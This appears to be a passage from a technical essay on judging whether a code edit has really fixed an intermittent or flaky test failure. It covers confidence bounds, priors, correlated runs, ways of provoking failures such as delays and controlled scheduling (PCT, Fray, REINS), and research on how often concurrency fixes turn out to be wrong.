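These mistakes are common among people with statistical training. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including students, researchers, doctors and statisticians, and found widespread misunderstandings in every group. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% confidence interval, all of which its designers considered false. Only about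 2% rejected all six, and experience made almost no difference. Other researchers have criticized that questionnaire. One of its "false" statements, that we can be 95% confident the true value lies in the interval, is close to Hanley's wording of the rule of three. But the review found similar difficulties in studies that used other questions. So a user who reads "95% confidence" in an agent's report will often think there is a 95% chance that the bug is fixed.

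Calculating the probability that the failure rate is below a given value requires a prior distribution, which is an assumption about which rates were plausible before the runs. If every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, 59 clean runs give a 95% probability that the rate is below 4.9%, almost the same as the confidence bound. Another common default, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, and gives about 3.2% from the same runs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* notes that priors meant to be neutral can give conflicting results when there are no failures, and recommends a prior based on what is already known.

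In the running example, the test used to fail about 5% of the time, and the agent edited the code for a reason. Neither default prior uses that information. Neither can be used to estimate the chance that the bug is completely gone, either, which is what the user cares about most. Both priors spread their probability smoothly over all possible failure rates and give no weight to a rate of exactly zero, so the probability that the bug is completely gone stays at zero however many clean runs there are.

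## When repeated runs tell less than their number suggests

The formula (1 − p)^n holds only if the runs are independent and the test conditions match those in which the bug appeared. The agent cannot tell from the results when either assumption fails, because it still sees an unbroken series of passes.

Suppose a bug causes failures in 20% of runs on one machine in ten and never on the others, so its average failure rate is 2%. If an agent makes a useless edit and then runs the test 150 times, the formula gives a 0.98^150, or about 5%, chance of no failures. But if all 150 runs are on one randomly chosen machine, the true chance is about 90%, because nine machines in ten never show the bug, and another thousand runs on the same machine would not lower it further.

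The next table spreads the 150 runs over more machines, chosen at random from a large pool.

| Machines | Runs on each | Chance of 150 clean runs after a useless edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 90% |
| 5 | 30 | 59% |
| 10 | 15 | 36% |
| 30 | 5 | 12% |
| 150 | 1 | 5% |

The formula is right only in the last row, where every run has its own randomly chosen machine.

Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra number, λ, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of n clean runs is then:

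(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p))^(n − 1)

If λ equals p, the runs are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − p)^n. In the running example, with p at 5%, a useless edit would produce 59 clean runs 4.8% of the time if the runs were independent, 20% of the time if λ were 0.5, and 70% of the time if λ were 0.9. To reduce that chance to 5%, the agent would need 112 clean runs with λ at 0.5 and 559 with λ at 0.9. If λ is 1, any number of clean runs gives no more evidence than one.

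A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), lists reasons why software failures cluster. Inputs that trigger a fault may arrive together, one failure may corrupt the program's internal state, or the program's environment may become steadily more stressful. Salako and Zhao consider it reasonable to assume that failures are independent when a system runs rarely and returns to the same state between runs.

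An agent can check whether the failures in its baseline cluster. Suppose it made 12 runs on each of ten machines and all six failures came from one machine. If every run were equally likely to fail, that would happen only about once in 400,000 times. The agent should then test the edit on that machine. The failure rate there is about 50%, so a useless edit would produce five clean runs only about 3% of the time. Even 59 clean runs on a different machine would be very weak evidence of a fix, because none of the other machines failed before the edit.

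### Test order, leftover files, clocks and seeds

Even on identical machines, the order of the tests can affect how often they fail. Lam, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Reproducibility and Characteristics of Flaky Tests Through Test Reruns*, ran Java test suites 4,000 times each, in batches of 100 on fresh virtual machines, and found 107 flaky tests. Of the 98 that ran in at least three orders, 70 had failure rates that differed significantly between orders, although earlier research had called many tests like these "non-order-dependent" because they could both pass and fail in the same order. For three quarters of the 98, more than half of the orders produced no failures.

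The figure of 70 may be too high. Most orders ran in only one batch, so differences between machines or times could partly explain the differences between orders. The significance test also assumed that runs were independent. But when Lam and colleagues studied the code of 28 tests, they found that at least 21 did depend on order.

Agents often run the failing test by itself because that is faster. When Lam and colleagues ran each of the 107 tests alone 4,000 times, 53 never failed. Others failed far more often alone than within their suites. One test in Riptide, a library for handling web responses, had 1.5 seconds to start a server and finish. It failed in 39% of runs alone but only 11% of runs within its suite, where Java had often already compiled the shared code into a faster form during earlier tests. When they repeated the test, its running time fell from about 1.5 seconds to 1 second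 after roughly five runs. If an agent loops such a test 59 times in one process, only the first few runs are in the slow state that causes the failure.

Leftover files can have the opposite effect. Three tests in a project called Noxy shared 152 network ports and marked each port they used with a file that they never deleted. On a fresh machine, the first 50 runs of the suite passed, and from the 52nd run on, all three tests failed. An agent would see no failures if it stopped after 50 runs or started a new machine for every run.

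Timely, a time-series database, had two tests that took their random seed from the clock. They failed only between about 58 minutes 20 seconds and 59 minutes 55 seconds past the hour, which is 2.6% of the time. Under the formula, that failure rate requires 113 clean runs for 95% confidence. An agent that started on the hour and finished within 30 minutes would get all 113 even if its edit did nothing.

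A fixed random seed makes every run repeat the same random choices. The Apache test described earlier failed only when a random byte was 0, or once in 256 runs. With a new seed for each run, 766 clean runs would rule out that rate at 95% confidence. With one fixed seed, all 766 runs would use the same byte, so the agent would learn no more from them than from a single run.

### Machines and load

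In *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023), Silva, Gruber and colleagues ran the tests of 52 projects 300 times under each of 16 combinations of processor, memory, disk and network limits. Of the 608 flaky tests they found in the whole study, 283 (46.5%) failed at a significantly different rate when resources were scarce. Processor limits mattered most in Java and JavaScript projects, and memory limits mattered most in Python projects, though the Python result was mainly due to one project.

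One of the Java tests failed in 2 of 300 runs with four processor cores and in 80 of 300 with a tenth of a core. If an agent took its baseline from the runs with a tenth of a core, it would need only ten clean runs by the formula. But if it then ran the test ten times with four cores, all ten runs would pass about 94% of the time even if the edit had fixed nothing.

Differences between real servers matter too. *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2024) analyzed 1.5 million test results from SAP HANA's build system, which uses about 1,000 machines bought over ten years. Longer-running tests and slower machines both had higher rates of flaky failures, each with a correlation of 0.74. Both correlations are between group averages, so individual tests and machines would follow the pattern less closely.

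Other kinds of complexity didn't have the expected effect. Tests that needed several machines failed less often than other tests, perhaps because their developers took more care over consistency. The failure rate also showed no linear relationship with load, even though on one day the system ran 1,363 tests an hour at 4 a.m. and 24,443 at 6 p.m. This is compatible with the results of Silva and colleagues, who limited each test's resources directly, because SAP counted tests across the whole system and its load balancer may have kept individual machines from becoming overloaded. An agent should therefore record the load on the machine that ran the test instead of relying on the time of day.

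A bug may also appear only when several conditions coincide, so varying one condition at a time can miss it. In their later study of HANA issue reports, Berndt and colleagues mention tests that time out only on a particular platform and races that occur only in certain environments.

Very long series of runs don't solve this problem. For *FlakeFlagger* (2021), the source of the 811 flaky tests mentioned earlier, Alshammari, Morris and colleagues ran each Java test suite 10,000 times in one standard setup, rebooting between runs and not shuffling the tests. Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues write in *Empirically evaluating flaky test detection techniques* (2023) that the researchers were "still detecting" flaky tests after 10,000 reruns. *FlakeFlagger* also reports that these runs detected only 28 of the 70 flaky tests that an earlier project had found in the same versions of the code, typically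 with fewer than 100 runs per project.

Alshammari and colleagues confirmed from the old logs that the other 42 were flaky, and suggest that more runs would have exposed them. But bad luck can't explain most of the gap, because a test that fails rarely enough to escape 10,000 runs would almost never fail in the first 100. For 42 such tests to fail there by chance, there would have to be thousands of rare flaky tests, and the 10,000 runs would have caught thousands of them instead of 811.

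Different conditions are a better explanation, because the earlier project shuffled the tests and used other machines. Thirty of the 42 missing tests also came from one project, Java-WebSocket, where Silva and colleagues found that 32 of 37 flaky tests were sensitive to computing resources.

### Many failures from one event

Failures of different tests often have a single cause. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the 10,000 runs and grouped tests that tended to fail in the same runs. It placed 606 of 810 flaky tests (75%) in 45 clusters, averaging 13.5 tests each. The typical project is less affected, since three projects supplied 402 of the 606 clustered tests and 12 of the 22 projects with flaky tests had no clusters.

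Network problems were the most common cause, followed by faults in outside services and other dependencies. Two tests in Apache Ambari, a tool for managing Hadoop, failed in the same 8 of 10,000 runs because a server refused the connection. An agent that counted 16 separate failures would count each event twice.

The same mistake could affect the running example. Suppose the 120 results came from running a suite of six tests 20 times, and all six failed in the same run. The baseline would be 1 failure in 20, which tells the agent little about the true rate. Likewise, if the agent ran the six tests together ten times after the edit, it would collect 60 passes, but the shared service would have had only ten chances to fail.

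### Why an agent's sandbox may not show the failure

Agents usually run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed resource limits. A typical example is *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can speed up applications. It gives each task four or eight processor cores and 4 to 32 GiB of memory, on one type of server, for up to eight hours. This uniformity makes agents' scores comparable, but it also removes variation that may be needed to trigger an intermittent bug. A failure seen only in production may require an older processor, traffic from many users or a server that has been running for two weeks. Continuous integration servers, which test every change automatically, may have a different mix of machines and many other jobs running at once.

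Sandboxes can also create timing problems. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing memory and time limits from a set of command-line tasks raised agents' success rates by 5 to 10 percentage points. Tasks that ran in parallel shared network bandwidth, which slowed their downloads. An agent that starts ten test runs at once in such a sandbox doesn't get ten independent samples, since one network slowdown can affect them all.

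A new job also doesn't always start from a clean state. In the experiments for *Scientific Agents* (2026), the cloud service sometimes reused a container (a packaged environment for running programs). When it did, it cleared only the working directory and kept installed packages and temporary files. The researchers hadn't logged which container each job used, so they couldn't tell which jobs had shared one. Noxy's port files would have survived between jobs in this setup.

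If a failure has appeared only on the build server, the agent should therefore test the edit there whenever it has access.

### Getting more from the same number of runs

The simplest remedy is to spread the runs over different machines, test orders, seeds and levels of load. Lam and colleagues recommend running many test orders a few times each. For the same reason, the 150 runs in the table give stronger evidence on 30 machines than on one. The agent should log the conditions of every run so that it can recreate them if a run fails.

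Spreading out the runs doesn't always help. Ten containers on one physical server still count as one machine if the bug depends on the processor. Some failures, like Noxy's, need many runs in the same place, so the agent should include a few long sessions. If it knows which machine or order produced the failure, it should concentrate its runs on that machine or in that order.

The agent can also count machines or sessions instead of runs. If a bug affects one machine in ten, 29 randomly chosen machines would all be free of it about 5% of the time. So 29 clean machines, with enough runs on each to expose the bug, support the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 10% of machines are affected. At the same confidence, one clean machine supports only the claim that fewer than 95% are affected.

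Counting sessions instead of individual runs can weaken the evidence enough to change the conclusion when failures cluster in a few sessions. Suppose the 120 baseline runs in the running example came from 12 sessions of ten runs, and the agent ran another 12 such sessions after the edit with no failures. Fisher's exact test on individual runs gives a p-value of 0.015. If the six baseline failures came from just three sessions, the comparison by session is 3 of 12 against 0 of 12, and the p-value rises to 0.11. If each failure came from a different session, the comparison is 6 of 12 against 0 of 12, and the p-value falls to 0.007.

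Test conditions can also change over time. If the agent runs the old code only in the morning and the new code only in the afternoon, a quieter network could explain the improvement. The agent can instead alternate the two versions on the same machine during the same period, so that both run under similar conditions and it can see whether the old code still fails.

In the one-machine-in-ten example, suppose the agent runs each version 75 times on one machine. On an affected machine, the old code would fail about 15 times, so 75 clean runs of the new code would be strong evidence that the edit helped. On any other machine, neither version would fail, so the agent would know that the comparison provided no evidence about the edit.

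The agent should choose at random which version goes first in each pair, because strict alternation can coincide with a repeating condition. It should also give both versions the same starting state, or files left by the old code may affect the new code. The main drawback is that half of the runs go to code already known to be faulty. If the bug is rare, the old code may need thousands of runs to fail even once, so the agent may first have to make it fail more often.

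## Making a rare failure frequent enough to test

If a test fails on 1% of runs, an agent needs 459 clean runs to rule out that rate at 99% confidence. If the agent can first change the test so that the unfixed bug makes it fail on 30% of runs, 13 clean runs are enough. McKenney uses these two rates to argue that anyone who wants highly reliable software has to learn to make failures more likely.

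Making the failure more frequent greatly reduces the number of runs needed, because each clean run is then stronger evidence that the fix works. At a 1% failure rate, each additional clean run multiplies by 0.99 the chance that an ineffective fix would have passed every run so far. At 30%, it multiplies that chance by 0.7. For rare failures, making the failure M times as frequent cuts the number of runs needed to about 1/M, as McKenney notes in slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference.

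Making the failure more frequent also reduces the number of runs needed to measure the baseline. In the running example, Fisher's exact test needed 136 clean runs after the 120 baseline runs to bring the p-value down to 1%, for a total of 256. Suppose the agent instead adds a delay that makes the unfixed test fail in 10 of 20 runs, then edits the code, keeps the delay and gets 10 clean runs. If the edit did nothing, the chance that all ten failures would fall in the first 20 runs is C(20, 10) / C(30, 10), or 0.6%, so these 30 runs are slightly stronger evidence than the 256.

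### Five ways to provoke a failure

McKenney lists five methods: adding delays, increasing the load, testing the suspected part in isolation, simulating unusual events and counting near misses.

A delay widens the gap in which another thread can interfere. Suppose the shared counter that loses counts has a gap of 10 nanoseconds between load and store, and another thread updates it about once a millisecond, at random moments. An update then lands in the gap in about one in 100,000 increments. If the agent inserts a one-millisecond delay between the load and the store, this rises to about 63% of increments.

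The agent first has to find where to put the delay. Races often corrupt the data involved, so McKenney suggests checking the locking around any corrupted data and adding delays before and after the code that uses it. Systematically adding and removing delays can then narrow down the location. Comparing failure rates across hardware, software settings and older versions of the code can also point to the part at fault.

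More load can mean more processors, faster disks or more network traffic. Changing the input size can help, because large inputs add complexity and small ones can make threads compete more often for the same data. Taking resources away can also work. When Silva and colleagues limited the Java test's processor time, it failed 40 times as often, which would cut the clean runs needed for 99% confidence from 689 to 15.

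Sometimes the rest of the program limits how heavily a test can stress the suspected part. The Linux kernel, for example, uses a mechanism called RCU to read shared data without locking. Normal use doesn't stress RCU enough, so the kernel has a module, rcutorture, that stresses it far more heavily.

Other bugs occur only after a rare event, such as a lost packet or a failed memory allocation. An agent can replace the allocation call with a wrapper that randomly fails as if memory had run out, so the error-handling code runs in many tests instead of almost none.

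A near miss is an event in which the fault has probably occurred but has not caused a failure. McKenney's example is a walking robot that falls once an hour but stumbles every few minutes. A developer who counts stumbles learns much sooner whether a change helped. For the HBase test that slept for two seconds, the developers could have logged how long the server took to start. A 1.9-second start would then have counted as a near miss, even though the test passed.

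### Near misses in the Linux kernel

The RCU bug that appeared about once every hundred hours shows how much time near misses can save. When a thread replaces data that others may be reading, it has to keep the old copy until those readers have finished, a wait called a grace period. The thread can register a callback, a function that the kernel runs after the grace period, for example to free the old copy. If the callback frees the old copy while a reader is still using it, the reader may read memory that now holds something else.

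The stress test counted an error only if one reader stayed active from when a thread registered a callback until the callback ran. That span covers the rest of the current grace period, all of the next one, and a further delay before the callback runs. But RCU's rules forbid a reader from lasting through even one full grace period, and McKenney treated a reader that did so as a near miss. Every error includes a near miss, but most near misses end before the callback runs, so the test doesn't count them as errors.

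Near misses occurred about once an hour. At that rate, about 4.6 hours of testing without a near miss gives 99% confidence that near misses have become less frequent. Reaching the same confidence about the errors themselves takes about 460 hours without an error. The developers identified the cause in less than a week and gained high confidence in the fix in less than a day. McKenney estimates that working from the errors alone would have taken months.

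He also says he was lucky that rcutorture already collected the necessary statistics. The near-miss count could include false alarms, because processors can disagree about when a grace period starts or ends. On the x86 and mainframe systems he mentions, false alarms occurred less than once per thousand hours, so a 4.6-hour test had less than a 0.5% chance of one. A false alarm would make a good fix look bad, which is usually safer than accepting a fix that doesn't work.

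This case was unusually favorable because an error couldn't happen without a near miss. Usually the two are only correlated. If the robot stumbles on carpet but falls because its battery cuts out, an edit that stops the stumbling gives no evidence that the falls will stop.

### From once a year to fifty times an hour

In *Hunting a TREE03 Heisenbug*, McKenney describes an even rarer RCU bug. His routine stress tests caught it once in July 2023 and once in August 2024, and he couldn't reproduce it either time. At one failure a year, 99% confidence in a fix would have taken 4.6 years of the same testing.

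In September 2024 he changed the test's configuration to track down some unrelated bugs, and this one came back. He then spent two months on experiments, many of them aimed at raising the failure rate. The table lists the failure rates he reached on 400 virtual machines and, for each rate, how long the test must run without a failure to give 99% confidence that the bug is fixed.

| Successive changes to the test | Failures per hour | Clean time for 99% |
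|---|---|---|
| New configuration, with 4 processors per machine instead of 16 | 0.5 | 9.2 hours |
| Interrupting the test's threads at random | 1 | 4.6 hours |
| Using only one type of grace-period request and checking it more often | 13 | 21 minutes |
| Turning off floods of callbacks | 17 | 16 minutes |
| Turning off another test feature and simplifying an internal data structure | 50 | 5.5 minutes |

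Several of these changes made the test lighter, so extra stress doesn't always produce more failures. The experiments also gave clues about the cause. The bug never appeared unless the test switched processors on and off, and in more than 100 failures, the processor that detected the problem had always just come online.

The higher failure rate also made it practical to add debugging code. Recording which processor a reader was using had halved the failure rate, which would have been a serious problem at one failure every two hours but was tolerable at 50 an hour.

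McKenney then changed two lines that looked wrong, and the failures stopped. Failures had been so frequent that a few minutes without one was strong evidence that the edit had an effect. But he couldn't explain why it worked, and he worried that it only made the failure much less likely. He removed the edit and traced the code further. One of the two changes was correct, but the other broke a guarantee that other kernel code could rely on. With only the correct change, every machine failed every few seconds, because a third piece of code also needed adjusting. The final version ran for many tens of hours on the 400 machines without a failure.

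Statistical evidence was never the problem with the first edit. It really did stop the failure, and it was still wrong.

### Taking control of the scheduler

Delays and load change the odds of a bad interleaving, but the operating system still decides which thread runs when. Controlled concurrency testing takes over that decision:

1. The tool adds a stopping point at operations through which threads can affect one another, such as taking a lock or using shared memory.
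2. It lets only one thread run at a time. Whenever that thread reaches a stopping point, the tool chooses which thread goes next.
3. It makes these choices at random or according to a search strategy, and records them. The recorded sequence is a schedule.
4. If the program crashes, fails a check or gets stuck, the tool can replay the schedule and get the same failure again.

Replay turns a failure that occurred on 1% of runs into one that occurs every time, as long as thread order is the only source of nondeterminism.

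*Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of this kind for Java. Fray leaves a program's own locks in place and adds extra ones to control which thread can proceed. On 53 programs with known bugs, Fray found 70% more bugs by choosing threads purely at random than Java PathFinder (JPF), an older tool that runs Java programs in its own virtual machine. It also found 18 bugs in three mature projects, Kafka, Lucene and Guava, by running 2,664 of their existing tests. The developers already knew about some of these bugs but had been unable to reproduce them. Elastic's *Concurrency bugs in Lucene* describes using Fray to track down one such flaky failure in the Lucene search library.

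### A guaranteed chance of finding the bug

Choosing the next thread by coin flip can leave a bug very rare. Suppose the bug appears only if one thread completes 22 steps before another takes its first. A coin flip at every step produces that order about once in 4 million runs.

Probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), which Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues introduced in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (2010), makes far fewer random choices. It uses three numbers:

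- **n** is the largest number of threads the program creates.
- **k** is the largest number of steps the program executes.
- **d** is the depth of the bug, the smallest number of ordering constraints that are enough to trigger it. "Thread B reads the variable before thread A sets it" is one constraint.

PCT gives the threads random priorities and picks d − 1 of the k steps at random. It always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something. When the program reaches one of the chosen steps, PCT moves the running thread below all the initial priorities. The chance that one run triggers a particular bug of depth d is then:

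P(failure in one run) ≥ 1 / (n × k^(d − 1))

A bug of depth 1 occurs if the thread that has to act late gets the lowest priority, which has probability 1/n. Each further constraint requires a priority change at the right step, which multiplies the probability by 1/k.

One of Burckhardt and colleagues' test programs was a work-stealing queue, in which idle threads take tasks from a busy one. It had two threads, 1,488 synchronization steps and a bug of depth 2. (Their tool counts only synchronization steps because priority changes elsewhere make no difference.) PCT guarantees at least a 1 / (2 × 1,488) chance of triggering the bug in each run, or about 0.034%, so an agent would need 13,703 clean runs for 99% confidence. Over a million PCT runs, the bug actually appeared in about 0.2% of them. At that rate, 2,301 clean runs would be enough.

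The same researchers also ran each program a million times under heavy load, without controlling the scheduler.

| Program | Failure rate under heavy load | Failure rate with PCT | Clean PCT runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes, a physics simulation | 0.74% | 49% | 7 |
| Pbzip2, a compression tool | none in a million runs | 70% | 4 |
| Dryad, a system for distributed computing | none in a million runs | 16% | 26 |
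| Work-stealing queue | none in a million runs | 0.2% | 2,301 |

Three of the four programs passed a million stress runs while still containing the bug. An agent that changed only a comment in Pbzip2 and repeated the stress test could therefore have reported a million clean runs. Four clean runs under PCT would have been better evidence of a fix than those million stress runs.

The guarantee also helps when an agent has never reproduced the failure, because the formula gives a minimum failure rate in advance. The guarantee applies only to the inputs tested, and only if the failure produces a visible symptom such as a crash.

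The agent also has to assume a depth, and the number of clean runs it needs rises steeply with that depth. For a program the size of the queue, 99% confidence takes 7 clean runs at depth 1, but about 20 million at depth 3. Burckhardt and colleagues expect many real bugs to be shallow, and those in their experiments were. An agent can find the depth by counting the ordering constraints if it has worked out which events must happen in which order to trigger the bug. Otherwise it has to guess.

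### Model checkers, race detectors and proofs

A model checker explores interleavings systematically instead of sampling them. If it covers them all and finds no failure, the result needs no confidence level, because no interleaving of that program on that input can fail. But the number of schedules is roughly n^k, which for the work-stealing queue is about 10^448. Many are equivalent, but usually far too many remain to explore.

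Bounded model checking therefore stops at a limit, such as two forced switches between threads. If the search finishes without finding a failure, none exists within that limit, but a bug that needs three switches could remain. CHESS, a Microsoft tool that tries schedules with few forced switches first, found the queue bug after about 200 runs.

Race detectors can get evidence from runs that pass, because they track how threads use memory and report data races even when those races did no harm on that run. If a detector reports a race on every run of the old code and no run of the new code, the agent has evidence that the race is gone, even if the race rarely made the test fail.

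However, many concurrency bugs involve no data race. *REINS* (Zhang, Pasareanu and Yang, 2026) gives an example from SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. A lock protects a list of compiled code blocks, and a separate flag records whether the list contains any blocks. One thread removes the last block, but before it clears the flag, another thread adds a new block and sets the flag. The first thread then clears the flag, so the engine behaves as if the list were empty, skips a safety check and crashes. Threads always hold the lock when they access the list, and every access to the flag is atomic, so a standard race detector does not report the bug.

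The same gap lets a bad repair pass. If an agent locks the lossy counter's load and store separately, the detector stops reporting the bug, but two threads can still load the same value and lose a count. The code has to hold one lock across the whole update.

*Mizzle* (2026) describes agents that avoid sampling by writing machine-checked proofs that a race exists. In one example, the agent worked out that two iterations of a parallel loop used the same array position. Each attempt took less than two minutes and cost under $0.56. Such a proof confirms the diagnosis but doesn't show that a later edit is correct.

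Proving that concurrent code meets its specification is harder. In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) removed parts of existing proofs for concurrent Rust programs and asked coding agents to restore them. The agents succeeded on 75–85% of the focused tasks but only 29–47% of those covering a full module. For most intermittent bugs, an agent will still need to run the program.

### Agents that search for the failing schedule

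Some recent tools build these searches into the agent's work. *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes ConFixAgent, which uses JPF to find a failing interleaving in a Java program. ConFixAgent then removes code that is unlikely to matter and gives the rest to a language model with JPF's report. JPF checks each patch, and the model gets up to five attempts. Removing this code cut the input by more than 90% and improved repair accuracy by 14%, although the main experiments used a GPT-4 model from 2024.

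For the evaluation, the researchers ran each repaired program 100 times under random scheduling and reviewed the final patches by hand. The 100 runs alone would be fairly weak evidence, because a program with a bug that random scheduling exposes on 1% of runs would still pass all 100 about 37% of the time. The manual review guards against a different problem, a patch that stops the failure by changing what the program does.

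REINS uses an agent to steer the search. The agent reads the code, suspects a particular bug and writes a plan that lists a few events in the order they must happen. The scheduler tries to follow the plan and makes all other choices at random. After each run, the agent learns whether the events happened in the planned order and whether the program failed.

A clean run is no evidence about the suspected bug if the planned order never occurred. A run that follows the plan can also mislead. REINS's first plan for the SpiderMonkey bug made one thread clear the flag after the other had set it. Every run followed the plan and ended normally, because the other thread set the flag again before anything read it. A second plan added the memory accesses before and after the flag was cleared, and the engine crashed. An agent testing an edit with the first plan would have seen only clean runs, whatever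 the edit did. A plan's clean runs on the new code count as evidence only if the plan has already produced the failure on the old code.

A good fix may also make the plan impossible to follow. If the SpiderMonkey developers update the flag while still holding the lock, the second thread can no longer get in between. The agent should then confirm that the lock, and not, for example, a changed line number, blocks the planned order.

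On 52 small programs with one bug each, REINS found 48 of the bugs, all within about 100 controlled runs, while other tools sometimes needed thousands. It wasn't faster overall, because the agent's reasoning brought the median time to about seven minutes. On larger programs containing 1,500 planted bugs, it found 769, compared with 731 for the best existing tool. It missed almost half even with up to five hours per program, so a search that finds nothing after an edit can have missed a bug that is still there, especially if it never found the original bug.

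DAPLab's *ConcurBugBench*, a benchmark still in development in July 2026, is meant to test finding, reproducing and repairing bugs separately. It has nearly 200 real bugs in Go, Rust, C and C++. Each bug has its own check for whether a repair removes the faulty behavior, because concurrency bugs have no common symptom that one tool could detect.

### When a forced failure misleads

An edit can block the interleaving that the agent forces but leave others possible. The Fray paper includes a small program in which one thread waits for a signal from another, and then each writes its own number to a shared variable. If the signal comes before the first thread starts waiting, that thread waits forever. If the signal comes at the right time but the threads write in the wrong order, a check fails. An agent that replays the schedule for the first failure could fix the wait and see every replay pass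 even though the second failure could still happen.

Replay also becomes less reliable once the code changes, because a recorded choice such as "switch threads at step 412" may now refer to a different operation. The agent should replay the old schedule where it still applies, then run a new search with different random choices.

Added delays can cause failures that would never occur in normal use. If a client gives up after four seconds, a five-second delay in the server will make it fail every time, even if the real server always answers within one second. The agent would then be fixing a problem it created. Some testing tools have a similar flaw, and the Fray paper mentions one that can report deadlocks that are impossible in the original program. Comparing the error message and stack trace with those of the original failure will catch many of these cases.

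Even a genuine failure may not have the same cause as all the others. Suppose a delay raises the failure rate in the running example from 5% to 50%, but only the bug behind five of the six original failures becomes more frequent. After the agent fixes that bug, the other one still causes about 0.8% of ordinary runs to fail, and ten runs with the delay would miss it more than 90% of the time. The agent therefore still needs some runs under the original conditions.

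A search also misses failures that the tool can't trigger or doesn't check for. Fray can reach every failure that thread order alone can cause, but only in programs without data races, timers or other sources of nondeterminism. It switches threads only at synchronization operations, so it can miss failures that need a switch between two ordinary memory accesses. REINS detects only crashes, failed checks and hangs, so it misses wrong answers from programs that finish normally.

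Many of the flaky tests described at the start fall outside these limits. Thread scheduling can't reproduce a dropped connection, a clock that ticks over between two readings or a database that returns rows in a new order. If one of those caused the 6 failures in 120 runs, ten thousand clean schedules would be no evidence that the edit worked. An agent can easily check for this by running the same search on the old code first.

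## Whether the edit is what stopped the failure

The probability that an edit removed the bug depends on both the clean runs and the prior probability, q. The prior is the probability we would give that the edit worked before counting the clean runs. Bayes' rule combines the two.

### Three explanations for 59 clean runs

Suppose the agent thinks its edit did one of three things: it removed the bug, cut the failure rate from 5% to 0.5%, or had no effect. It gives these a prior probability of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so q is 0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the chance of seeing the clean runs if that explanation is true, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. For a complete fix and n clean runs:

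P(complete fix | n clean runs) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.995^n + 0.2 × 0.95^n)

| What the edit did | Prior | Chance of 59 clean runs | Prior × chance | Probability after 59 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the bug | 60% | 100% | 0.600 | 79% |
| Left a 0.5% failure rate | 20% | 74% | 0.149 | 20% |
| Nothing | 20% | 4.8% | 0.010 | 1% |

The 59 clean runs almost rule out the possibility that the edit did nothing, but they are only weak evidence against a partial fix. If the edit only lowered the failure rate to one in 200, the test would still pass 59 times in a row about three times out of four.

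More clean runs slowly lower the probability that the fix is only partial, to 7% after 299 runs and 1.6% after 598. But these figures assume that a partial fix leaves a failure rate of 0.5%, which the agent picked to keep the arithmetic simple. A real partial fix could leave any rate. If it left 0.05%, the probability of a partial fix would still be 20% after 598 clean runs.

The uncertainty in the 5% baseline matters much less here. Averaging over the failure rates that are plausible after 6 failures in 120 runs raises the probability that the edit was useless from 1.3% to about 1.5%.

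### Where the prior can come from

The same 59 clean runs can support very different conclusions, depending on the priors. The priors below are illustrative. Each group of three numbers gives the probabilities of a complete fix, a partial fix that leaves a 0.5% failure rate, and no effect.

| Basis for the edit | Prior | After 59 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent demonstrated the cause and removed it | 90%, 8%, 2% | 94%, 6%, 0.1% |
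| The agent has a plausible explanation | 60%, 20%, 20% | 79%, 20%, 1% |
| The agent guessed | 10%, 20%, 70% | 35%, 53%, 12% |
| The agent changed a comment | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0%, 0%, 100% |

After a guess, the most likely explanation for the clean runs is a partial fix.

To demonstrate a cause, the agent has to test its explanation, however convincing it is. For the HBase test that slept for two seconds, the agent could make the server take three seconds to start, then check that the old test fails every time with the original error message and that the new test waits and passes. After that, it can reasonably start with a high q. The remaining doubt is mostly whether another cause produced some of the original failures.

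An agent can also give a high prior to a repair that makes the failing interleaving impossible, for example with a lock, but it has to check that the repair covers every route to the failure. *VeriFix* (Li, Yi and Huang, 2025) gives an example from Aget, a download program. When the user stops a download, Aget saves the number of bytes each thread has fetched, then the total. If a thread fetches more data between those two steps, the saved total doesn't match the saved counts. The obvious repair is to use one lock for both the saving code and the code that counts HTTP downloads. But FTP downloads go through a different function that doesn't take the lock, so they can still cause the mismatch, and a test that uses only HTTP would never detect it.

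The VeriFix tool looks for such gaps by treating both the program's inputs and the order of its threads as unknowns. A constraint solver searches for a combination that still triggers the bug. If the tool gets through every reachable path, it has verified the fix, but if it runs out of time first, the result covers only the paths it explored. Without a tool like this, a bad lock can go unnoticed for a long time. In one repair to the Sling web framework, each object used its own lock to protect a map that they all shared, so threads could still access the map at the same time, and nobody identified the mistake for two years.

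### The record of similar fixes

If the agent can't demonstrate a cause, it can start from how often similar fixes have worked. Yin and colleagues found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of all the post-release fixes they sampled were incorrect. For concurrency fixes the figure was 39%, which, taken at face value, gives a q of about 0.6, as in the running example.

The figure doesn't apply exactly to an agent's edit, because it describes fixes that human developers had already released and so leaves out mistakes caught before release. Li and colleagues cite research in which nearly 70% of concurrency fixes were wrong on the first try. If q were 0.3 and the other two explanations split the remaining probability equally, 59 clean runs would raise the probability of a complete fix to only 52%.

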